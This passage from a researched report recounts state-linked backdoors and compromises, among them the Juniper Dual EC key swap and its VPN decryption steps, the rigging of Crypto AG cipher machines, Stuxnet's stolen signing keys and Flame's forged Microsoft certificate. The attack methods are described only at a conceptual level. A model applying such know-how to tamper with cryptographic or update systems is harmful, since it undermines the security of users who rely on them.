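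Juniper's first patch restored its original Q, which would have given access back to anyone who knew the original d. In *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, Worrall (January 2016) promised to replace both generators within six months but still maintained that Dual EC with Juniper's own points was adequate.

### Proof that the attack works

Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on a real device, a Juniper SSG 550M. They generated their own Q with a d that they knew and put that Q into version 6.3.0r12, one of the versions that had contained the intruder's point. They then connected to the device over three differently configured VPNs and recorded the traffic. In each case, the attack had the same stages:

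1. Read the device's nonce from the recording and use d to recover the generator's state.
2. Run the generator forward to predict the device's private Diffie–Hellman number.
3. Combine that number with the other side's public value to get the first set of keys, and decrypt the rest of the setup messages.
4. Work out the final keys in the same way and decrypt the VPN traffic.

The researchers decrypted all three connections using only the packets recorded from each. The attack fails against the older version of the key-exchange protocol if the connection uses a strong shared password, though the attacker can guess a weak one by trying a list of likely passwords. The newer version lacks this protection.

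The experiment proves that whoever chose Q could read this traffic, but not that the intruders did. Bloomberg noted that no victims other than Juniper had surfaced by 2021.

### Who changed the key, and who wanted Dual EC?

The day after Juniper's announcement, Reuters reported in Fortune's *‘Rogue Code’ Found in Juniper Networks Software* (2015) that outside experts suspected a state. In an October 2020 Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, two people familiar with the case said investigators had blamed the Chinese government. The two would not describe the evidence.

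In September 2021, Bloomberg reported that the intruders were APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen. In this account, the hackers stole ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. They soon returned, reached the server where Juniper prepared new versions, and changed Q. In 2014 they came back and added the password. Juniper noticed both break-ins at the time but took them for attempts to steal trade secrets.

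The Chinese foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence. The attribution to China is plausible and comes from people in a position to know. But nobody has published the document or the technical evidence, so it remains an unconfirmed report, as does the account of the NSA's payment to RSA.

Bloomberg also reported that Juniper adopted Dual EC because the Defense Department insisted on it as a condition of some future contracts. Its sources were a former senior American intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Their account fits a 2016 message, seen by Reuters, in which Juniper told the security researcher Andy Isaacson that it had added Dual EC to meet a "customer requirement". The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. The employees said Juniper knew when it adopted Dual EC that some experts suspected a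 backdoor.

In June 2020, three senators and 13 representatives asked Juniper why it had added the Dual EC algorithm and how the key had later changed, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*. Juniper Networks (2020) answered that July. It blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the nation, and said it does not put backdoors in its products. SecurityWeek reported that the company also told the members a customer had asked for Dual EC. It would not say whether the customer was a government agency, and said nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

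In the letter, Juniper claimed that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. This is probably true of the break-in itself, since the hackers did not need Dual EC to get into the company's network. Once inside, they could also have planted something else, as they did with the password. But Dual EC made the VPN backdoor much easier to hide, because the intruders had to change little more than one number. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding such access to a program that lacks it usually takes extensive changes, which somebody may notice.

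The NSA has said even less. Its officials told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but the agency later said it could not find the report. Several Democratic members of Congress wrote to the agency in January 2021. *Lynch joins letter questioning NSA response following supply chain hacks*, from Rep. Stephen Lynch's office, lists their questions, including whether the NSA knew of a backdoor when it submitted Dual EC to NIST and whether it had asked Juniper to use particular values of P and Q. Wyden later told Bloomberg that the agency had refused to answer his questions about its role.

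Nobody outside knows whether the NSA ever had access through Juniper's original Q. If the NSA supplied that Q and kept d, the intruders took over a working American backdoor. If Juniper generated Q so that nobody knew d, no usable backdoor existed until the intruders made one. The NSA had other ways into these firewalls, since GCHQ had developed exploits for at least 13 NetScreen models with the NSA's knowledge, according to a leaked 2011 document cited by Bloomberg.

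Either way, the case counts against NOBUS. The argument for exclusivity was that nobody else could calculate d, and as far as anyone knows, nobody else could. The intruders instead chose a new d and replaced Q to match. The NSA could not prevent that because it did not control the security of Juniper's servers. The American government was a Juniper customer, so a weakness that originated with the NSA may have exposed the government's own communications.

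### Three other losses of control

In an earlier case, intruders took over wiretapping functions meant for police in Vodafone's Greek network. The network's telephone exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, contained software for lawful interception, which lets police listen to a suspect's calls under a warrant. Vodafone had not bought the system for managing such wiretaps, but a software upgrade had installed the functions that carry them out. From 2004 to 2005, the intruders used hidden programs to switch on these functions and copy calls to prepaid mobile phones. They tapped about a hundred people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several of his ministers. Ericsson found the programs in March 2005 while investigating undelivered text messages.

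Greek investigators later sought the arrest of a man they identified as a CIA officer at the American embassy. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden documents and interviews, that the NSA had been involved. The wiretapping is well established, but American responsibility for it is not, and no court has ruled on it. Unlike in the Juniper case, the intruders used a function that Ericsson had built for legitimate use. They needed no cryptographic key, only enough access to the exchanges and knowledge to run the function without leaving the usual records.

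EternalBlue was an exploit, a program for breaking into computers through a flaw in how Windows shares files. The NSA did not plant the flaw. According to press reports, it found the flaw and used it for years without telling Microsoft. Hayden defended decisions of this kind. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other tools. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they had been stolen from the NSA.

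In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted hospitals across England. The destructive program NotPetya also used it in June. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

The NSA is not solely responsible for this damage, because Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and NotPetya also spread by other means, including stolen passwords. But if the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier, users would have had years to install the patch. Unlike Dual EC, EternalBlue needed no secret number, so anyone with a copy could use it as effectively as the NSA.

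The most recent case is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies. An American law called CALEA requires carriers to keep their networks ready for court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers compromised these wiretap systems at several carriers and could target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Nextgov's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). The FBI has said the hackers copied some of the information carriers had collected for law enforcement.

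At the Senate Commerce Committee's December 2025 hearing, *Signal Under Siege* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell said that the group had breached at least nine American carriers and that the wiretap systems had become "an open door" for Chinese intelligence. There is good evidence that the hackers reached these systems, but it is less clear that they used them to enter the networks, since American and allied agencies have described the group breaking in mainly through known flaws in routers and similar equipment. Nextgov reported Cantwell's complaint that AT&T and Verizon had apparently stopped the security firm Mandiant from giving her its assessments, so outsiders have had little chance to settle the question.

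Unlike a backdoor or Dual EC, these wiretap systems were not hidden. They had no trapdoor to keep others out, and their safety depended on the carriers' ordinary security. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also obliges carriers to protect this data, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) explains. The commission rescinded its post-Salt Typhoon rules that November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2026).

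### What keeps access exclusive?

A defender of NOBUS could reply that these are only the failures. The CIA and the BND read messages from Crypto AG's machines for decades. Buchanan also thinks the doctrine worked well for a time, when many of America's adversaries used digital technology without knowing how to secure it. Nobody is publicly known to have calculated the d for the NSA's own Q.

These examples show that access can last, but states probably lose exclusive control of their backdoors more often than the public record shows, because a rival who takes over a backdoor has as much reason to keep quiet as the state that planted it. Juniper's customers learned of the swapped Q only because the company reviewed its own code more than three years after the swap.

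The cases differ mainly in what a rival needs. With Dual EC, a rival needs one chance to change the manufacturer's code, because the public half of the key is just a number in the software. A company that updates its software often provides many such chances. With an exploit like EternalBlue, a rival needs only a copy, which they can get from a leak or perhaps by capturing the program when the agency uses it against them. With a wiretap function, they need to control the equipment that runs it.

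Physical resources are harder to steal, because a rival cannot copy a cable landing station or Hayden's four acres of supercomputers the way it can copy a file. Buchanan gives the example of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, for which many systems use the same few large prime numbers. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could break one such prime a year, and breaking a single widely used one would let its owner decrypt traffic on about two-thirds of the world's VPNs. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether it has built such a machine. Another rich state could also build one, so this advantage may not last. Buchanan believes that NOBUS is ending as adversaries grow more capable and companies encrypt more by default.

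The NSA seems to have become more cautious. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that before it seeks a backdoor, the agency must now weigh the possible fallout and arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary finds and manipulates it. The NSA declined to describe its rules, and Wyden's aides said it had refused to give them even the gist. A former senior NSA official said the agencies were still seeking special access to commercial products because they considered it too valuable to give up.

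## What did the CIA and the BND do with Crypto AG?

The CIA and the BND secretly bought Crypto AG in June 1970 and used it to sell many governments cipher machines whose encryption American and German codebreakers could break. Owning the manufacturer let the agencies decide how the machines worked without influencing a standard or breaking into a server. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994, and the company sold its business in 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF disclosed the operation in February 2020.

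Much of the detail comes from leaked internal histories. According to NPR, Greg Miller of the Washington Post obtained a secret CIA study, and ZDF obtained a similar account by the BND. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, also examined the CIA study. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), it had no doubt that the study was authentic, but found it often imprecise and sometimes wrong about events in Switzerland. Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists on technical matters, draws on both histories in *Operation RUBICON*.

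### Hagelin's understanding with the Americans

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded Crypto AG, made a fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of a portable cipher machine. He became a close friend of William Friedman, one of the army's leading codebreakers. In the early 1950s American codebreakers could read most foreign governments' messages, many of them encrypted on Hagelin's older machines. Friedman feared that a stronger model, the CX-52, would end their ability to do so.

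Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell strong machines only to countries Washington approved. Friedman's superiors at first refused because they did not trust Hagelin, but Hagelin acted as though they had agreed. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2020) show that Friedman brought an authorised proposal to Hagelin's Swiss headquarters in February 1955, and that Hagelin promptly accepted it.

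A 1957 memorandum in the same collection describes a new line of machines with several levels of security. Countries aligned with the West would get the strongest encryption, friendly neutrals such as Finland would get weaker encryption, and countries of "doubtful orientation", including India, Indonesia and Egypt, would get the weakest. "Secret marks" would distinguish the instructions for each level. The National Security Archive thinks customers may have received different manuals for the CX-52, which was easy to break on some settings, but the exact method is unknown. These papers come from American government files, so the evidence for the early understanding does not depend on the leaked histories.

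In November 1960 the CIA put its arrangement with Hagelin in writing, paying him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The Americans had mainly been keeping strong machines away from certain countries, but from 1965 the NSA also designed the encryption for new models, so Crypto AG could sell a breakable machine to almost anyone.

### The purchase

In 1967 the French cipher bureau approached Hagelin about buying Crypto AG jointly with the Germans. After two years of hesitation, the CIA and the BND excluded the French and bought the company for about $7 million, each paying half. The shares changed hands on 4 June 1970, and a memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA its half.

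A Liechtenstein law firm posed as Crypto AG's owner, and a German trust company handled the shares, which carried no owner's name. According to Crypto Museum, the law firm did not know about the BND and the trust company did not know about the CIA. If anyone asked too many questions, the German electronics company Siemens would claim to be the owner. Siemens also ran an advisory board through which German codebreakers could influence designs. The NSA's designs reached Crypto AG through a CIA front company and the American manufacturer Motorola.

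### How the owners weakened the machines

Crypto AG sold two grades of machine, which the Swiss committee calls "strong" and "weak". An agency could break the weak ones with realistic effort. The partners at first agreed that all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy strong machines. The NSA then took Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and even Belgium off the list, while the BND objected to selling weak machines to allies. An alliance with the United States therefore did not guarantee access to strong machines.

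An electronic cipher machine of this period used a secret key to generate a long stream of bits, which it combined with the message. The recipient's machine generated the same stream from the same key and used it to recover the message. Many such machines made the stream with shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at each step. The bit that drops off the end becomes output, and the machine fills the gap at the other end by combining bits from chosen positions.

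A simple register of this kind with 16 places repeats after at most 65,535 steps, and anyone who learns 32 consecutive bits of its output can work out its rule and predict the rest. Designers therefore combined registers in more complicated ways, but even an expert might miss a shortcut for breaking a particular combination. Peter Jenks of the NSA found a way to design registers whose output looked random but which the agency could exploit.

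The HC-500 series, which Crypto AG began selling in 1977, used an algorithm by Jenks that Motorola had programmed into a microprocessor. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, found he could break the algorithm if he knew only 100 characters of the original message. An attacker could realistically know that much, because official messages often contain predictable addresses and phrases. By then Crypto AG had sold more than 1,700 of the machines.

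The NSA designed a replacement algorithm that blocked Spörndli's attack, but the agency could still break it with more computing power. To install it in the portable model, engineers had to solder in three new memory chips. Argentina's navy independently discovered the weakness that June, demanded an explanation and accepted the NSA's fix. In 1981 Crypto AG introduced another algorithm that resisted even an advanced version of the attack, but Crypto Museum considers it as exploitable as the earlier ones.

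These weaknesses had no equivalent of Dual EC's secret number d, so anyone skilled enough to find one could use it. One exception was a voice encryptor that hid the key in the opening signal of each transmission. Italy, Egypt, Austria and Yugoslavia found weaknesses in Crypto AG machines. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France shared the weakened algorithms in a secret alliance called Maximator, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

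According to a CIA history quoted by The Daily Beast, "at least two (and possibly as many as five or six) foreign countries" read messages encrypted with Crypto AG machines. Access was therefore far from limited to "nobody but us", though the known beneficiaries were mostly American allies. In 1988 Swiss police learned that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to buy the machines through intermediaries. There is no public evidence that those services used the machines to find the same weaknesses.

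### Keeping the staff in the dark

The chief executives knew who owned the company, but most of the staff did not. Engineers sometimes designed strong algorithms, but managers told them to use weaker ones from an outside adviser. Engineers also repaired weaknesses when customers complained, which made those customers' messages harder for the owners to read.

The head of research, Peter Frutiger, strengthened a voice encryptor for the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer read its traffic. The chief executive dismissed him in March 1977, although the CIA and the NSA thought an angry former employee would be more dangerous. Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, saying he had known about the operation, cooperated with it, and then left for reasons of conscience. The company soon hired another able engineer, Mengia Caflisch, who broke the repaired HC-500 encryption and designed a data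 encryptor the NSA could not read. Crypto AG had built 50 of the data encryptors before the NSA could supply a weaker chip.

The owners solved part of this problem by recruiting Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who knew the secret. He replaced his colleagues' strong designs with weak ones and reassured suspicious customers. After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines discovered that Britain and the United States had broken their ciphers. Widman persuaded them that the codebreakers had broken only their old voice scramblers, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

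### How much the agencies could read

More than 100 countries bought the machines, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. Crypto Museum lists about 60 countries as targets, along with the United Nations, and describes Crypto AG in the 1970s as the preferred supplier to 80–90% of the world market. It also gives these figures for what the NSA could read, largely from the leaked histories:

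| Date | Traffic the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 57% of all the encrypted messages it intercepted, against an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG |
| About 1980 | 96% of traffic from the electronic machines that the agencies had influenced |
| About 1980 | 50% of traffic from the CX-52, and 82% from older mechanical machines |
| 1988 | 80–90% of Iranian messages, or 19,000 in the year |

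No outsider has been able to check these percentages against the NSA's records. The CIA had some reason to overstate its success in its own history, which calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". The figures also leave out the most important targets of the Cold War. *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (The Diplomat, 2020) points out that the Soviet Union and China relied on their own encryption technology and avoided Crypto AG.

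Honest competitors also limited what the agencies could read. The NSA could read only about 7% of traffic from the new machines of Gretag, a Swiss rival whose owners refused to sell to the agencies. A BND officer wrote that Crypto AG's owners responded by cutting prices and running smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment.

### Hans Bühler and the warnings that failed

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, on charges that included spying. The Iranians did not mention rigged machines, and the CIA later concluded that they had probably wanted someone to trade for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested. The BND paid $1 million for his release after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half. Bühler came home in January 1993, and Crypto AG fired him that March. He then told journalists that the company had put backdoors in its machines for German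 and American intelligence.

The affair alarmed the German government, which was also worried about costs and about spying on its European partners. The CIA bought out the BND in June 1994 for $17.1 million. According to BND sources, the Americans then changed some algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them. The CIA maintained that it kept its promise to share the intelligence.

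Swiss police had heard much the same accusation in 1977 from Crypto AG's former head of research, evidently Frutiger. The army's signals office eventually examined a neighbouring country's machine and reported in 1983 that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user documentation. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of the 21 could describe any alleged manipulation. The police closed the inquiry in 1995 without establishing who owned the company.

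That December the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. It cited the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola that an NSA cryptographer had attended. Der Spiegel published a similar story in 1996. Crypto AG's chief executive blamed disgruntled employees and called the other allegations "pure invention". In 1997 the police gave the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive findings. The press reports were detailed and largely correct, but they did not end the operation, and the company stayed in business for another two decades.

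### What Swiss intelligence knew

In November 2020, the Swiss committee published its finding that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG. The service also knew that the company exported weak machines. The police might have solved their case with this information, but during their investigation the service told them it had no evidence of foreign agencies behind the company.

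The service collected technical details of the weak algorithms so that it could read foreign messages. After 2001 it continued to obtain these details with American consent. Philippe Bauer, a committee member, said this had helped Switzerland during a hostage dispute with Libya, according to Swissinfo. The committee concluded that the arrangement was legal but that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

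Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew about the operation. They did not tell their military superiors or the parliamentary committee, and the service did not tell any defence minister until August 2019. In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Bundesrat, Switzerland's government, accepted that the intelligence was useful and that the service should have told political leaders. It also reported that federal prosecutors had closed a criminal case about the company's exports. The prosecutors assumed that the machines contained weaknesses for intelligence agencies to exploit, but found that the cooperation had had a sufficient legal basis since 2002.

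This official record is the strongest evidence for the operation's later years because it draws partly on Swiss files preserved in a former command bunker. It does not confirm the percentages in the CIA's history.

The committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. The committee therefore considered it irresponsible for the government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But according to Electrospaces, SRF reported that another Swiss firm, Omnisec, had sold weakened devices to federal agencies and the bank UBS. Crypto Museum lists Omnisec among the firms that Western intelligence owned, and buying from a domestic company does not help much if a foreign state secretly owns it.

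By then both firms no longer existed. Crypto AG sold its product range to a Swedish entrepreneur in January 2018, and its owners liquidated the old company in October 2019, a few months before the press reports.

### Anom and the exploding pagers

The FBI has used covert ownership more recently, against criminals. In 2018 an informant hoping for a lighter sentence offered it Anom, a new encrypted phone service for organised crime. The FBI ran the service with help from the Australian Federal Police. Anom's software attached a master key to each message so that the police could decrypt a copy.

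When the police announced the operation in June 2021, they said they had collected about 27 million messages from some 12,000 phones in more than 100 countries and made over 800 arrests. The FBI did not itself review messages from phones in the United States. A third country collected the copies of the messages under a court order and passed them on.

Anom shows that an American agency was still willing to run a communications company under false pretences long after the Cold War. The evidence is much better, since the police announced the operation and prosecutors used the messages in court. However, the FBI aimed the product at criminals, so the case is little help in judging how likely a backdoor is in an ordinary American phone or messaging service.

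Israel used front companies for a more violent operation, an attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. That November, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the pager operation. Retired Mossad officers later said on American television that their agency had sold Hezbollah the devices through companies that nobody could trace to Israel.

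Crypto AG's owners wanted customers to keep using its machines for as long as possible, whereas the pagers had to work normally only until a radio signal set off the explosives hidden in their batteries. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. They carried the name of Gold Apollo, an established Taiwanese manufacturer, so the brand gave no sign of tampering either. Gold Apollo said that a company in Budapest had made them under licence.

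## How did Stuxnet and Flame exploit trusted signatures and updates?

Software companies use cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to fake than the brand name on Hezbollah's pagers. Computers rely on these signatures to decide which programs and updates to trust. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, signed parts of it with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies. The makers of the spyware Flame forged a certificate so that Windows accepted their program as an update from Microsoft. There is good evidence that the United States and Israel made both programs, but neither government has acknowledged them.

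### How a computer decides to trust a program

A company that signs its software has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Code signing then works in three steps:

1. The company calculates a hash of the program and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature.
2. It distributes the program with the signature and a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the company.
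3. The user's computer calculates the hash again, uses the public key to compare it with the signature, and checks that the certificate traces back to an authority it trusts.

If anyone changes the program after the company signs it, the hashes no longer match. The check matters most for drivers, which let Windows control hardware and have almost unlimited power over the computer. Since Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have not loaded unsigned drivers.

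A signature is trustworthy only if the company keeps its private key secret, the authority issues certificates only to the right companies and for the right purposes, and nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash. Even then, the signature does not show what happened to the program before the company signed it. Juniper's intruders changed the source code before the company built its official release, so a signature could not have exposed them.

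### Stuxnet's stolen keys

A Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. The program included drivers that hid its files, and these carried valid signatures made with a key stolen from Realtek, a large chip maker. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the attackers signed a driver on 25 January 2010, and the certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate nearly six months later, on 16 July. Kaspersky, another antivirus company, had thought revocation unfeasible because it would make much of Realtek's legitimate software unusable.

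The day after the revocation, the security company ESET found a new Stuxnet driver with a JMicron signature. ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries* (2010) pointed out that JMicron had offices in the same Taiwanese science park as the company whose certificate had been revoked. At first it was unclear whether someone had tricked a certificate authority into issuing a new certificate in JMicron's name. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) confirmed that JMicron used the same certificate for its own drivers, so the attackers must have had access to JMicron's private key.

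Nobody has shown publicly how the attackers got the keys. Symantec speculated that someone had physically entered both companies' premises. Kaspersky described two theories then in circulation, that a malicious program had stolen the certificates or that an insider had. The theft was probably not a one-off, because Duqu, a spying program that shared code with Stuxnet, later carried a driver signed with the key of a third Taiwanese company, C-Media.

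### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and local networks, looking for computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It did no sabotage on most of them, because it altered controllers only if they matched a particular industrial system. That system was evidently the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas.

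Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Stuxnet raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while the operators saw data showing that everything was fine. Stuxnet also hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controllers' code. Zetter writes that its makers wanted to cause gradual damage that the engineers could not trace, to slow the programme until Iran returned to negotiations.

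Unlike Dual EC and Crypto AG's machines, which exposed their users' secrets, Stuxnet made equipment malfunction while it reported normal operation. It is the clearest such case in the American and allied record. Encryption would not have helped the Iranians, since the attackers did not need to read anything. To detect the sabotage, the operators would have needed measurements of the centrifuges that did not pass through the infected controllers.

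SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes an older program, fast16, which has components dating from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It also spread across the local network, so an engineer who checked a result by repeating the calculation on a neighbouring computer would probably get the same wrong answer. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that it falsified results in two commercial simulation programs. The attackers had added support for an older version of the software after a newer one, which suggests that the victims had gone back to the older version to try to get rid of the errors.

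### How much damage did Stuxnet do?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred this number from international inspectors' reports. According to the Christian Science Monitor's summary of the figures, Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and Iran had taken about 1,000 out of use by 18 February 2010.

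Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary and wrote only that the losses "could have resulted" from Stuxnet. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, though not usually in such numbers. By October 2011, Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), was stating without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges.

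Iranian officials confirmed an attack but not its scale. Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran the country's nuclear agency, said that "Westerners sent a virus" to its nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges, though both he and Salehi had reasons to play down the damage.

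Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thought the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute noted that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop the programme, but Iran might have enriched more without it. Stuxnet probably broke a substantial number of centrifuges, and 1,000 is a reasonable but unconfirmed estimate.

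The stolen signatures probably contributed little to those losses. The earliest version in Symantec's dossier, from June 2009, had no signed drivers, and Symantec traced no new attack between July 2009 and March 2010. By March 2010, the inspectors had already recorded the missing centrifuges. The signatures would have helped the later versions spread without arousing suspicion.

### Flame's forged certificate

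Flame was an espionage program that researchers found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. Once it had infected one computer on a local network, it could intercept other computers' requests to Windows Update and send those computers a copy of itself. When they checked the copy's signature, the certificates appeared to lead back to Microsoft.

Flame's makers exploited a weakness in MD5, a 128-bit hash function from 1992, to sign programs as Microsoft without needing Microsoft's private key. A certificate authority signs only the hash of a certificate, so if two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The attackers got a Microsoft service to sign a harmless certificate, then transferred the signature to their own certificate, which had the same hash and could be used to sign programs.

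Two files with the same hash are called a collision. With a sound 128-bit hash function, someone would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to match one particular hash, but only about 2⁶⁴ to find any two files that match each other. Similarly, you would have to meet about 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares your birthday, but in a group of 23 there is an even chance that two people share one. Because of flaws in MD5, finding a collision takes far fewer than 2⁶⁴ attempts. Flame's makers used a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with two different texts and calculates extra data to add to each so that their hashes match.

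This danger was publicly known by 2008, when a team that included the cryptographers Marc Stevens and Alexander Sotirov used such a collision to create a fake certificate authority that web browsers would trust. Microsoft still used MD5 in a service that issued licences for remote-access software, and had by mistake left that service's certificates valid for signing code.

Stevens, who worked at the Dutch research centre CWI, analysed Flame's certificate with software he had written to detect such forgeries. He first assumed that the attackers had used the method he published in 2009, but he found a new variant. He said in CWI's announcement that its design "required world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens later worked out more of the method in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. But Fillinger (2013) had cautioned in *Reconstructing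 the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* that he could not conclusively test his explanation of one feature with only one forged certificate to study.

Sotirov estimated that the forgery cost 10 to 100 times as much as the 2008 attack, because the attackers had to obtain Microsoft's signature within a very short time. His slides, *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, left open whether the attackers had a faster algorithm or more computers. Stevens agreed that the timing made the attack more expensive, but thought too little was known about the method to estimate the cost, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*. The new mathematics strongly suggests that a state with its own expert codebreakers was responsible, but doesn't identify which state.

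Microsoft responded on 3 June 2012 with an emergency update that made Windows distrust three of the company's own certificates. Microsoft also stopped the licensing service from issuing certificates that could sign code, and changed Windows Update to accept only certificates reserved for updates. These changes closed the route Flame had used, but Windows users still have to trust whoever controls the update keys, just as users of a hosted AI model have to trust whoever can change the model.

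### Who made them?

In June 2012 the New York Times, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that Stuxnet was part of an American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games, which began under President George W. Bush and accelerated under Barack Obama. Zetter adds that Bush authorised the sabotage after seeing the results of a test in the United States in early 2006, and that a Dutch mole installed the program in Iran in 2007. In 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty to lying to FBI agents who were investigating the leaks about the operation.

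The Washington Post reported later that June that the two countries had also developed Flame together. Antivirus researchers found a piece of Flame's code in the 2009 version of Stuxnet, which supports the report by linking the two teams but does not prove who employed them. The United States and Israel therefore very likely created Stuxnet and likely created Flame.

The origin of fast16 is less certain. Its name appears in an NSA tool that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, in a list of programs that NSA operators might find on a target's computer. The entry includes a note that there was nothing to see and that operators should carry on. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers fast16 "probably US in origin", but the note would also make sense if an ally had written the program.

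### Routers intercepted in transit

The NSA has also tampered with hardware between the factory and the customer. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an NSA document from the Snowden files, describes how the agency intercepts servers and routers on their way to its targets and takes them to a secret location. Its staff install "beacon implants", devices or programs that later contact the NSA, then repackage the equipment and send it on.

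Photographs with the document show people opening a box that carries Cisco's logo. The NSA called such interceptions some of the "most productive operations" of its hacking unit, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, quotes a fuller copy, which describes an implant that contacted the NSA after several months and allowed the agency to explore the network around it. The document is stronger evidence than a budget request because an NSA manager was describing work the agency had already done. It does not give the number of shipments the NSA opened, and Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that it has no information about specific Cisco products.

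### What the vendors knew

No public evidence shows that Realtek, JMicron, Microsoft or Cisco cooperated in these operations, and Cisco complained to the president about the interceptions. Siemens's role is less clear. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that the company had worked with an American government laboratory in 2008 to find weaknesses in its own controllers. Siemens described this as routine security work, but Stuxnet's makers may have benefited from the results.

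Customers were therefore at risk even when their vendor was honest. More careful vendors might have protected them better. Microsoft, for example, could have prevented this forgery by abandoning MD5 sooner. A vendor's location made little difference. The attackers exploited Taiwanese, German and American companies, apparently because their targets used or trusted those companies' products. Equipment shipped from the United States was probably easier for the NSA to intercept. A buyer could reduce that risk by choosing a Taiwanese router, but would still depend on the manufacturer to keep its signing key safe.

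## What can the United States compel a company to hand over?

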